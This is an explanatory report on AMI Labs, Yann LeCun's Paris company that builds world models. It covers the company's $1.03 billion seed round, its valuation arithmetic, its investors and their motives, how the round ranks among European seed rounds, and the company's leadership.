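# AMI Labs' $1.03 billion funding round and its plan to build world models

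## What AMI Labs is and how it came to be founded

Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, is an artificial intelligence research company in Paris. Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who had long led AI research at Meta, co-founded it in December 2025. On 10 March 2026, the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, though it had no product to sell yet. It plans to build world models, AI systems that predict how a situation will change, especially as a result of their own actions. Most of the industry's money had gone into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LeCun is among the best-known critics of the belief that making these models larger will lead to human-level intelligence.

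### Language models, embeddings and world models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "she filled the kettle to make a cup of", the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, high for "tea", lower for "coffee" and close to zero for "gravel". It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview of LeCun by the Google executive James Manyika, discusses why this works so well for language. The next word is uncertain, but the number of possible words is finite, so a network can assign a probability to each one. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

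The encoder is the part of the system that turns an input, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The pressure, volume and temperature of the air in a bicycle tyre are a rough equivalent. With them you can predict that the tyre will get harder in the sun, and you don't need the position and speed of each molecule. LeCun uses the gas law as his example of a good representation because it discards almost everything about the gas and keeps what the prediction needs. In a neural network, training determines the numbers rather than a person. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and few correspond to a named quantity such as temperature.

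LeCun's other example, the planets, shows how much depends on the choice of numbers. Seen from the Earth, some planets at times appear to travel backwards across the sky, and astronomers who put the Earth at the centre needed complicated rules to predict this. Putting the Sun at the centre gives a simpler explanation, which is that a planet seems to reverse when the Earth overtakes it. Only the way of describing the observations had changed.

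A world model, in LeCun's definition, takes the state of the world now and an action that one imagines taking, and predicts the state that follows:

next state = f(present state, action)

An action-conditioned world model takes the present state and a proposed action as inputs and predicts the result. For example, given a glass near the edge of a table and a push with the elbow, a good model predicts broken glass on the floor without anyone having to push it. LeCun also recognises world models without actions, as in astronomy, where nobody can move a planet to see what happens. Action-conditioned models matter more for robots, because a robot can use them to compare possible actions before taking one.

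*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language survey of the field, compares the two technologies using the example of a falling glass. Asked what happens when someone knocks a glass off a table, a chatbot produces a long analysis involving gravitational potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six answers that the glass broke. Both answers are right. The example illustrates that the child learned by watching things fall, while the language model learned from descriptions of falling.

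AMI Labs wants its systems to learn from cameras and other sensors, much as a child learns from its senses. On its home page, the company describes sensor data as continuous, high-dimensional and noisy, and argues that systems which try to generate the future in full handle it poorly because it is so hard to predict. Its world models are meant to learn abstract representations, predicting the embedding of what comes next rather than its pixels. LeCun calls this design the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

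### Where the idea of a world model comes from

AI researchers generally trace the idea of a world model to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind has a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions. In 蒋's account of the argument, a person with such a model can mentally try out alternatives and choose a response before an event happens. Later psychologists built on this with the theory of predictive processing, in which the brain continually makes predictions about the world and corrects them using sensory information.

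Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990. He proposed using recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward over time, to predict what an agent would observe, and training the agent on those predictions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach in 2018 in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. In their system, one network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Another network predicted the next embedding from the current one and an action, and a small controller chose the actions. In one experiment, the agent practised dodging fireballs entirely inside its own model's predictions, then used what it had learned in the actual game. The 2018 system therefore already predicted embeddings, but it learned them by reconstructing the original frames,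 a step LeCun wants to drop.

LeCun set out his own version in June 2022, while still at Meta, in a position paper called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He put a world model at the centre of a design for a complete agent that could reason, plan and act, and he proposed the joint-embedding architecture as the way to train it. The term "world model" and the basic idea already existed. LeCun contributed a claim about how a machine should learn such a model, and AMI Labs is based on that claim.

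The term "world model" has since broadened. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whom 蒋 quotes, complains that it has become a label for whatever current AI systems lack, and that researchers haven't agreed on which features of the world such a model should capture. LeCun uses the term in a sense close to Craik's, to mean a model inside an agent that the agent consults before acting.

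### Yann LeCun and his exit from Meta

LeCun was born near Paris in 1960. He earned his doctorate there in 1987 with a thesis on machine learning, spent a year in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and joined Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in 1988. There he led the development of convolutional neural networks for reading printed and handwritten characters. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so if it learns to spot a pen stroke in one corner, it can spot that stroke anywhere. Companies used a cheque-reading system that he helped to build, and from about 2013 the same type of network became the dominant method of image recognition. LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika that these networks made automatic emergency braking in cars possible. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science,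 with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

Yann LeCun has been a professor at New York University since 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to set up its research laboratory, FAIR. He spent five years as FAIR's founding director and seven as the company's chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He ran FAIR on a principle he took from Bell Labs of hiring the best people, giving them what they needed, pointing them in a good direction and leaving them alone.

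In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work. As a result, LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Alexandr Wang (SiliconANGLE, *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy*, 2025). Wang had founded the data-labelling company Scale AI, and became LeCun's manager after Meta invested $15 billion in the company (Small, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, 2026). Press accounts of LeCun's departure emphasise this change. Smith's *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (2025) noted that it coincided with Meta's turn towards more powerful language models under Wang.

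LeCun's explanations for leaving Meta grew blunter over time. In his farewell post, the only reason he gave was that he wanted to continue a research programme he had pursued for years with colleagues at FAIR, New York University and elsewhere. At a conference in December 2025, he called Silicon Valley "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and said that his kind of research had to leave for Paris. He later told WIRED that doing the same thing as other language-model companies was "not my interest". Abdullahi's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* quotes LeCun's account of telling Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". By that account, Zuckerberg answered that they could work together. Meta did not invest in AMI Labs, though the two companies have discussed a partnership.

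LeCun gave his harshest account in an interview with the *Financial Times*. He admitted that the published test results for Llama 4, the language model Meta released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The Decoder reported these remarks, along with LeCun's objection to taking instructions from Wang. He called Wang young and inexperienced, and described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled".

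Much of this is LeCun's own account of a former employer. He has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account of the Llama 4 affair is that of a colleague from another part of the company. The research disagreement is well documented and older than the quarrel. In February 2025, two months before Llama 4 came out, he gave a talk in Paris laying out the programme that his company now pursues under the same name, and advised researchers not to work on LLMs. Wang's promotion may have decided when LeCun left, but the disagreement had already begun. LeCun was still giving his reasons in July 2026, when *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covered his appearance at the RAISE conference.

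### From the first reports to the announcement

The company went from rumour to a billion dollars in four months.

- 11 November 2025: The *Financial Times* reported that LeCun would leave Meta to start a company. Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, wrote the same day that he had told colleagues of his plans.
- 19 November 2025: LeCun confirmed the news on Facebook and said he would go at the end of the year. This is the date in the report that Channels TV (2025) carried; Smith puts the confirmation on 18 November.
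- 15 December 2025: The founders registered the company in Paris, about two weeks before LeCun's time at Meta ended.
- 18 December 2025: LeCun announced on LinkedIn that Alexandre LeBrun would be chief executive, with himself as executive chairman. LeBrun had founded Nabla, a French company that makes AI software for doctors. Facebook had bought an earlier company of his, Wit.ai, and he had then worked under LeCun at FAIR, as TechCrunch recounted in *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup*.
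- 19 December 2025: Smith reported that LeCun was in talks to raise €500 million at a valuation of about $3.5 billion.
- 10 March 2026: The company announced the finished round, which at about €890 million was well above that target.

Some reports, including a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI*, date the announcement to Monday 9 March, but the company dates its own notice to Tuesday 10 March. The difference is almost certainly due to time zones. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) is time-stamped 5:00 UTC on 10 March, which was 6 a.m. on Tuesday in Paris and 10 p.m. on Monday in San Francisco.

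### The name and the four aims

The company's name and programme both come from LeCun's years at Meta. In the Paris talk of February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he said his group at Meta called its goal Advanced Machine Intelligence and pronounced the initials as *ami*, French for "friend". He preferred this to the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. He told Manyika that if it were general, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. By advanced machine intelligence he means the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, which need not reach the human level.

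AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) commits the company to systems with four properties. The first is that they understand the real world, which for LeCun means learning from sensory data how objects behave, much as infants learn about gravity by dropping toys from a high chair. The second is persistent memory. The notice doesn't define the term, but AI researchers commonly use it for a system that keeps what it has observed and can draw on it much later. The third is the ability to reason and plan. For LeCun, this means that a person states the desired outcome and the system searches for a sequence of actions that its world model predicts will lead there.

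The fourth aim is that the systems be controllable and safe. In the February 2025 talk, LeCun said they should be so "by design", unlike language models, whose makers add these properties by fine-tuning, a further round of training after the main one. In his farewell post, at least as Smith quotes it, he left this aim out of his stated goal, which was to build systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason and plan complex actions. The aim was included again by the launch in March.

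## The terms of the round and the claim to Europe's largest seed

AMI Labs' launch notice of 10 March 2026 gave the size of the round but not the company's valuation. Bloomberg Law reported a valuation of $3.5 billion "not including dollars raised", and The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* gave the same pre-money figure.

### What the new investors hold

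The pre-money valuation is the value that a company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is higher by exactly the sum invested, because the company now has that cash in the bank. For AMI Labs:

post-money valuation = $3.5 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion

new investors' share = $1.03 billion ÷ $4.53 billion ≈ 22.7%

Suppose the company had 3.5 million shares before the round. At a pre-money value of $3.5 billion, each share costs $1,000, so the investors' $1.03 billion buys 1.03 million newly issued shares and the total rises to 4.53 million. The earlier shareholders have as many shares as before, but their stake falls from 100% of the company to 77.3%.

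If the $3.5 billion valuation were post-money, the company would have been worth only $2.47 billion before the deal, and the new investors would hold 29.4% of it.

Even with the right valuation, 22.7% is only an estimate. Start-ups usually set aside a block of shares, the option pool, for future employees. If AMI Labs created a 10% pool after the round, everyone's holding would shrink by a tenth, leaving the new investors with about 20.5%. Investors often insist that the pool come out of the earlier shareholders' portion, in which case the new investors would still hold 22.7%. Investors also usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders receive anything if the company sells for a low price. The launch notice mentions no such terms. The post-money figure is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the number of all shares, so if the new shares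 carry extra rights, it somewhat overstates the value of the founders' ordinary shares.

### From €500 million to €890 million

In December 2025, LeCun was seeking €500 million, then worth about $586 million, according to Smith. Three months later, the company had raised 78% more than that target, while its reported valuation was still $3.5 billion.

How to interpret demand for the shares depends on whether the $3.5 billion in the December report was a pre-money or post-money valuation, which the report did not specify. If it was pre-money, the price stayed the same and AMI Labs sold 22.7% of the company instead of the planned 14.3% or so. If it was post-money, the plan valued the company at about $2.9 billion before the investment, and the final price was a fifth higher. Either way, investor demand increased the amount raised much more than the price.

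AMI Labs has given little explanation for the increase. In its notice, the company attributes the money to investors "who believe in our vision", which explains why they bought shares but not why the company sold more than it had planned. Two reasons seem likely. More investors may have wanted to take part than a €500 million round could accommodate. A research company with no revenue also has good reason to take money while it is available, since it may need years to produce results that would persuade anyone to invest again.

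The euro figure varies slightly between sources, probably because they used different exchange rates. The company's notice gives about €890 million. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026) gives €883.3 million and dates the deal's closing to 19 March, nine days after the announcement.

### Why a billion-dollar round is called a seed

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, before its Series A. It normally raises a modest sum, which pays a small team to build a first product and test demand for it. Tech.eu (2026), a news site that tracks European technology companies, listed the 15 largest European seed rounds of 2025. The largest was $70 million, raised by Gradium, a French company that develops AI models for speech, and the smallest were $20 million each. AMI Labs raised nearly fifteen times as much as Gradium.

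The round is called a seed because it was AMI Labs' first big sale of shares, made when the company was less than three months old. LeCun called it "our seed round", although the company announced it only as a "round". PitchBook also classes it as a seed and ranks it fifth among Europe's largest venture deals of the first quarter of 2026. The four companies ranked above AMI Labs had all moved past the seed stage. They include Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology, and the German robot maker NEURA Robotics.

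By most other measures, the round doesn't look like a seed. According to The Decoder, the company started with about a dozen employees, so it had raised roughly $86 million per employee. Tech.eu (2026) counted €1.4 billion of seed funding for all European technology companies in the first quarter of 2026, and AMI Labs accounts for more than 60% of that. The next largest seed on the list, for the Dutch defence company Onodrim Industries, was €40 million. The quarterly total is therefore poor evidence that European start-ups in general were finding money easily.

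Other start-ups also stretched the term "seed". At the end of January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a calculation by Crunchbase, which keeps a database of start-up deals, that more than 40% of the year's seed and Series A money so far had gone into rounds of $100 million or more. The examples included a $480 million seed round for the AI lab Humans& and a $252 million one for Merge Labs, Sam Altman's brain-computer interface company. In December, the trade article *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) described another such deal as a sign of how far the definition of "seed" had stretched in AI. For a small group of famous researchers, the first round now pays for a computing budget that a company once could have raised only over several rounds, by showing results.

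### How long the European record lasted

Tech.eu's *Yann LeCun’s Paris-based AI world model startup raises more than $1BN* (2026) quotes a statement in which LeCun called the round "one of the largest seeds ever, probably the largest for a European company". Crunchbase's data supported him, and a Crunchbase News story reproduced on CryptoRank describes the round as the largest seed ever for a European start-up.

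Oreskovic (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, ranked AMI Labs' round as the second-largest seed round in the world, behind the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in June 2025. Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded that company in the United States, and Fortune (2025) called its seed round record-breaking.

AMI Labs held the European seed record for 48 days. On 27 April 2026, Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, announced a seed round of $1.1 billion. David Silver, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded the company to build a system that discovers knowledge from its own experience. Muvija M, reporting for Reuters, called the round Europe's largest seed financing to date and noted that the British government was investing alongside the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed. Cooley, Ineffable's law firm, makes the same claim in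 *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) and gives the post-money valuation as $5.1 billion. The comparable figure for AMI Labs is its post-money valuation of $4.53 billion, not its pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion.

Ineffable still held the record in the autumn. In September, Fortune (2026) called its round the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and Tech.eu's *AI funding in 2026* (2026), with data to 18 November, ranks Ineffable's €936 million ahead of AMI Labs' €885 million. That ranking covers only AI companies, but seed rounds in other industries are far smaller. The two rounds together make up about three quarters of the €2.4 billion in seed money that Tech.eu recorded for European AI companies in 2026.

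These rankings depend on what the compilers count as a seed round. PitchBook lists a larger early deal than either, €1,044.5 million for the German company Cloover in January 2026, but classifies it as early-stage venture capital. As a seed round, it would have taken the record before AMI Labs announced its round. Tech.eu lists a €555 million round for Recursive Superintelligence under "other", but counting it as a seed round would not have changed the top two places.

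AMI Labs has fallen further in the worldwide ranking of seed rounds. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December 2026 that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion. Jeff Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, founded the company in August with three colleagues to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. LeCun is one of its more than 200 individual investors. Webrazzi's *Yapay zeka şirketi Discovery Loop, 1,2 milyar dolar tohum yatırım aldı* (2026) describes Discovery Loop as based in the United States, so its round does not change the European ranking.

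| Company | Base | Announced | Seed round | Place in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | June 2025 | $2 billion | – |
| Discovery Loop | United States | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | – |
| Ineffable Intelligence | London | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | 1 |
| AMI Labs | Paris | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | 2 |

In early December 2026, AMI Labs' seed round was the second-largest in Europe and at best the fourth-largest in the world. It may rank lower worldwide because start-ups don't have to publish what they raise.

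### What the money is for

Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, has named computing power and talent as the company's two main costs. The computing power comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the multiplications needed to train a neural network. A lab can buy these chips or rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, and a large training run uses thousands of them for weeks. Talent is expensive because the people AMI Labs wants to hire could also work for Meta, Google or OpenAI.

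At first the staff will have cost little compared with the sum raised. Even at $1 million each, a dozen people would cost $12 million a year, just over 1% of the round. That cost will rise as the company hires, which could happen quickly. Dean's company had a founding team of 43 about three months after its launch.

How long $1.03 billion lasts therefore depends mainly on how many chips the company uses. The table below illustrates this using only assumed inputs, so it is not a forecast. It assumes that a high-end AI chip rents for $3 an hour and runs all year (8,760 hours), which comes to $26,280 per chip. It also assumes that each employee costs $1 million a year, including taxes and office space.

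| Illustrative case | Chips rented | Staff | Cost of chips per year | Cost of staff per year | Money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | 2,000 | 50 | $53 million | $50 million | 10 years |
| Medium laboratory | 5,000 | 100 | $131 million | $100 million | 4.5 years |
| Large training programme | 20,000 | 200 | $526 million | $200 million | 1.4 years |

The rental price matters less than the number of chips. Raising the price from $2 to $4 an hour would cut the time the medium laboratory's money lasts from about 5.5 years to about 3.7, while moving from the medium case to the large one cuts it by more than two thirds. A company that spent the first years on small experiments and scaled up only once a method worked would spend at a rate between those of the first two rows for most of that time, and could then use up the rest of its money quickly.

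The estimate leaves out revenue, interest on the unspent money and any further fundraising, all of which would make the money last longer. It also leaves out the cost of robots, cameras and collecting sensor data. A language-model company can start with text from the internet, but a company that wants its systems to learn what happens when a machine pushes, grips or drops something may have to pay for some of those recordings.

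## The investors and their reasons

AMI Labs raised its $1.03 billion from venture capital firms, manufacturers, family fortunes, two state-owned investors and wealthy individuals. The company named 26 of them in its launch notice, counting Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee as one. The table sorts them by kind.

| Kind | Investors that AMI Labs named |
|---|---|
| Lead investors | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital, Bezos Expeditions |
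| Other investment funds | SBVA, New Legacy Ventures, Alpha Intelligence Capital |
| Companies and their venture funds | Nvidia, Samsung, Sea, Publicis Groupe, Toyota Ventures, ZEBOX Ventures |
| Family holding companies and funds | Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault, Association Familiale Mulliez, Artémis, Aglaé Lab |
| State-owned investors | Temasek, Bpifrance Digital Venture |
| Individuals | Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel, Mark Cuban, Jim Breyer, Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee, Mark Leslie |

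Most of the individual investors made their money in technology. Schmidt ran Google, Niel founded the French telecoms group Iliad, and Breyer was an early investor in Facebook. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web.

### Missing names, wrong names and undisclosed amounts

The company's list is the best source on who took part, but it is incomplete. The notice also mentions "other investors and angels across the world" (angels are people who invest their own money). The French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs — Investor & Team Explorer*, an unofficial tracker, collects the rest from public announcements. A later update put the total at 89, although the tracker's categories add up to 87. The tracker also lists Jeff Bezos separately from Bezos Expeditions, and several fund partners separately from their funds, so the number of separate investment decisions was smaller.

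Some of the extra names come from the investors themselves. C4 Ventures announced that it had joined the round, and so did FuturePlay, a South Korean firm, according to Asia Business Daily's *FuturePlay Invests in AI Luminary Yann LeCun's "AMI Labs"*. The games investor BITKRAFT lists AMI Labs in its portfolio, and its *AMI Labs* page has the entry "Apex Funds AIC" under "Leadership". This may mean that BITKRAFT invested through a fund connected with Alpha Intelligence Capital. Such an arrangement would explain why some investors don't appear on the company's list.

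Other published names are mistakes. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, named Khosla Ventures as an investor and left out Cathay Innovation. It cited SiliconANGLE, but SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) lists Cathay instead, so DigitalToday probably confused the two firms. The database StartupIntros (2026) names Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as the lead investor, but AMI Labs lists Nvidia itself, and not as a lead. An AFP report in Columbia Gorge News says that Toyota invested, but the investor was Toyota Ventures, the car maker's venture capital arm. AMI Labs identifies Samsung only by the group's name, while Bloomberg Law specifies Samsung Electronics.

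AMI Labs hasn't disclosed how much each investor paid, but one investor, the Seoul venture capital firm SBVA (2026), says it committed €30 million. That is about 3.4% of the round and buys roughly 0.8% of the company at the post-money valuation. AMI Labs hasn't disclosed who holds board seats either. The French Tech Journal's tracker lists Dana Settle, a co-founder of Greycroft, as a board member, but Greycroft's announcement doesn't mention a seat.

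### The five lead investors

A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, and the others accept them. Most seed rounds have one or two leads. AMI Labs had five, perhaps because it needed so much money. Cathay Innovation, for example, manages a little over €2.5 billion, so funding the whole round alone would have taken more than a third of that.

Cathay Innovation, a Paris firm founded in 2015, backs start-ups and introduces them to large corporations. Its chief executive, Denis Barrier, gave his reasons in *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), beginning with LeBrun, whose previous company, Nabla, Cathay had backed from its early days. Barrier described their first discussion of AMI Labs as a conversation between partners who already trusted each other, not a pitch. He then argued that world models would let AI reason about cause and effect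 in the physical world, and said that AI now needed a company rooted in Europe but global from the start.

Greycroft, a New York venture capital firm, put more weight on where the technology might sell. In *Investing in AMI*, Settle and Deveney (2026) expect it to be used in industrial systems, robotics and manufacturing. They also believe in the scientific argument, but say their conviction comes from the team. LeBrun impressed them in an early meeting with how clearly he had planned the steps from basic research to working systems.

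Hiro Capital, based in London and Luxembourg, invests in robotics, games, defence and what it calls spatial computing, meaning software that works with three-dimensional space. It normally invests from Series A onwards, but made an exception for this seed round. One of its partners is Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later worked with LeCun at Meta. In the firm's announcement (Hiro Capital, 2026), Clegg said that the chance to build world models in Europe made him more enthusiastic. The firm also called the round "heavily oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than AMI Labs accepted. Hiro has an interest in making the deal sound popular, but its claim is consistent with the round having grown well beyond LeCun's first target.

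HV Capital, a Munich firm, makes the European argument most strongly. In the firm's *World Models*, partner Alexander Joël-Carbonell hopes that AI companies in Berlin, London and Paris can act as a counterbalance to the United States and Asia, and calls world models "a predominantly European phenomenon". That last claim is hard to accept, because World Labs, one of the best-funded companies in the field, is American, and so are two of AMI Labs' five lead investors. HV's practical case is more convincing. Today's robots do preprogrammed tasks well but perform badly in unfamiliar places, and self-driving cars have similar trouble with foreign roads and traffic rules. A system that could predict what would happen in a place it had never seen would be valuable to the makers of both.

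Bezos Expeditions manages the personal investments of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. His reasons for investing can only be inferred, but he has also put money into AI for the physical world elsewhere. In June 2026, his own start-up, Prometheus, raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion (Soumillon, 2026, *Prometheus lève 12 milliards de dollars pour l'IA physique*). Prometheus aims to build an "artificial general engineer" for industry. It could become a customer of AMI Labs or a competitor, and Bezos would own part of both companies either way. Amazon isn't on the list of investors, but it uses many robots in its warehouses and would also benefit from better ones.

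Several of these investors knew the founders well before the deal. LeCun and Laurent Solly, the chief operating officer, both sit on Hiro's advisory board. According to the French Tech Journal, LeCun and another co-founder, Pascale Fung, also advise Alpha Intelligence Capital. Knowing founders for a long time helps an investor judge their competence and honesty. It also makes the investment weaker evidence about the technology, because someone who trusts LeCun may accept his scientific argument without testing it. The public statements show little sign that the investors assessed the technology independently. Cathay and Hiro describe it in the same words, evidently from a shared press release, and none of the four firms cites an experiment.

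### What industrial investors could gain

LeBrun has said that the industrial companies among the investors may be interested in partnership, which would give them a reason to invest before AMI Labs has a product instead of waiting to buy it.

SBVA has said so most openly. It plans to connect AMI Labs with large Asian companies for proof-of-concept projects, small trials that test whether a technology works in practice. It also wants Korean start-ups in its portfolio to adopt world models early. SBVA paid for its stake from three funds. The newest fund's limited partners, who supply its money but don't manage it, include the online retailer Coupang and the industrial group Doosan. Coupang publicised the investment on its website, next to a description of its driverless forklifts and sorting robots. Coupang doesn't say that it will use AMI Labs' technology, but a warehouse full of moving machines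 and parcels is an obvious place to try it.

Toyota Ventures invests in startups for the car maker. Its Frontier Fund covers mobility and robotics, among other fields, according to Toyota. World models could help with both self-driving cars and factory robots, so the investment fits the fund's purpose, but it doesn't commit Toyota to using the technology in its vehicles.

Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault is the holding company of the Dassault family, whose businesses include making military and business aircraft. Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup* reports that LeCun hopes to have applications for aeroplane engines, cars and robots in three to five years. Engines carry many sensors, and an operator would like to know how using an engine differently would affect its wear. An aircraft group could supply both this problem and the sensor recordings needed to work on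 it.

Sea, a Singapore company, owns the online marketplace Shopee. The Mulliez family association has interests in the supermarket chain Auchan and the sports retailer Decathlon, and ZEBOX Ventures belongs to the shipping group CMA CGM. All three investors have links to businesses that move large numbers of goods through warehouses, shops or ports. Cameras in those places could record what happens when a person or machine picks up a box, drops it or stacks it badly. AMI Labs may otherwise have to pay for this kind of data. The launch notice doesn't mention a data-sharing agreement.

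Samsung Electronics makes phones, household appliances and memory chips. It could use world models in its devices, and it would sell more memory if the models became popular, since AI chips need a lot of it. The advertising group Publicis has a less obvious connection with the physical world. It already builds AI systems for its clients and has announced a centre with Nvidia to help them adopt the technology, so it would benefit from learning early about a possible successor to language models. Its motive may also be simply financial, as it probably is for Artémis and Aglaé Lab, which are linked to the luxury groups Kering and LVMH.

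A cheque like SBVA's is a small expense for companies of this size, and a manufacturer can sensibly invest even if it believes AMI Labs will probably fail. Suppose a working world model would save a car maker $1 billion, early access is worth a tenth of that, and the chance of success is only 20%. Early access alone would then be worth $20 million, before counting any rise in the value of the shares.

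### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia makes most of the specialised chips used to train AI systems, and AMI Labs expects computing power to be one of its two main costs. Some of Nvidia's investment could therefore return to it as sales. If AMI Labs rents chips from a cloud provider, the money would reach Nvidia indirectly, through the provider's chip purchases.

Economists call this vendor financing, which critics describe as circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $50 million in a start-up, which spends it all on chips that cost $15 million to make. The chip maker gets its $50 million back, reports $50 million of sales, and owns shares that in effect cost it the $15 million it spent making the chips. The shares are a bargain only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When chips are scarce, another customer would have paid $50 million for them, so the shares effectively cost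 the chip maker $50 million.

When a seller funds its own customers, the reported sales can look like independent demand, and investors may overestimate how fast the market is growing. Fortune (2025) described this worry in September 2025, when Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI. By August 2026, Nvidia was reportedly discussing financial guarantees of almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project, and DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) warned of a domino effect if the AI boom ended. The Financial Times column *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* (2026) points out that a supplier with shares in its customer gains on both the chips and the shares if the customer succeeds, and loses on both if it fails.

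Defenders of the practice reply that it is old and often sound. Siebert's *The AI Financing Panic Is Missing the Real Risk*, a broker's article, rejects the common comparison with Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers around 2000 and suffered when they couldn't repay. The article argues that Nvidia's customers pay within weeks. The Financial Times column adds that Nvidia has $80 billion in liquid assets and generates around $200 billion of cash a year, so it could survive the failure of one or two customers. According to the column, guarantees are more worrying than shares, because a shareholder can lose only what it paid, while a guarantor may have to take over a customer's debts.

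The reply is convincing for AMI Labs, because even paying for the entire round would have taken only about two days' worth of Nvidia's yearly cash. It matters more to AMI Labs whether Nvidia's investment limits its choice of chips. The launch notice mentions no promise to buy from Nvidia, but the terms of the deal are private.

Nvidia may care more about the market than about one customer's orders. If robots and cars come to rely on world models, training and running those models will require chips. Its rival AMD seems to have reasoned similarly. In *Investing in World Labs*, AMD's venture arm explains that it has backed the company more than once because simulated environments could help robots learn. In September 2026, Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* reported a far bigger commitment to World Labs.

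### Public money from Singapore and France

Temasek, an investment company owned by the government of Singapore, and Sea, a private-sector company from the same country, both invested in AMI Labs. In an article on the website of Singapore EDB, the government agency that promotes investment there, LeCun calls both investments important to his venture and praises the local talent and his existing links in Asia. One of the company's four offices is in Singapore. Its head, Min Lin, previously worked at Sea, according to the French Tech Journal. It is not known whether Temasek asked for an office in return for its investment.

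The French state invested through Bpifrance Digital Venture, a fund of its public investment bank. President Emmanuel Macron also congratulated LeCun on X and called his company "the France of researchers, builders and the bold", as AFP reported in Digital Journal. In June 2026 the economy ministry added AMI Labs to the Next40, its selection of the 40 most innovative French start-ups, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026).

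Neither Temasek nor Bpifrance has disclosed how much it invested, so the share of the round that taxpayers funded is unknown. Together they probably have little voting power, because all the new investors combined hold only about 22.7% of the company.

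## The leadership and the four offices

All six leaders of AMI Labs used to work at Meta. Five worked in its research laboratory, FAIR, and the sixth ran Meta's business in Europe. By early December 2026, none had announced that they were leaving AMI Labs.

### LeCun as chairman, LeBrun as chief executive

LeCun is executive chairman, a title that usually means leading the board while also working inside the company. Capacity's *AI godfather, Yann LeCun who thinks LLMs are a dead-end* (2026) reports that he does not intend to run daily operations. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes a deliberate division of work in which LeCun sets the long-term scientific direction and Alexandre LeBrun manages the company.

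The arrangement lets LeCun keep his other job, a named chair in computer science at New York University's Courant Institute (INSEAD, *Yann LeCun*). It also resembles his later years at Meta, when he was chief scientist and no longer ran FAIR.

In August 2026, LeCun also became a partner in the venture capital firm 224 Ventures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* that Shaun Johnson, an experienced AI investor, runs the firm, which had more than $100 million under management at its launch. The other new partner was Oriol Vinyals, a co-founder of Discovery Loop. The firm writes cheques of $1 million to $5 million for start-ups valued at less than $100 million and does not lead rounds.

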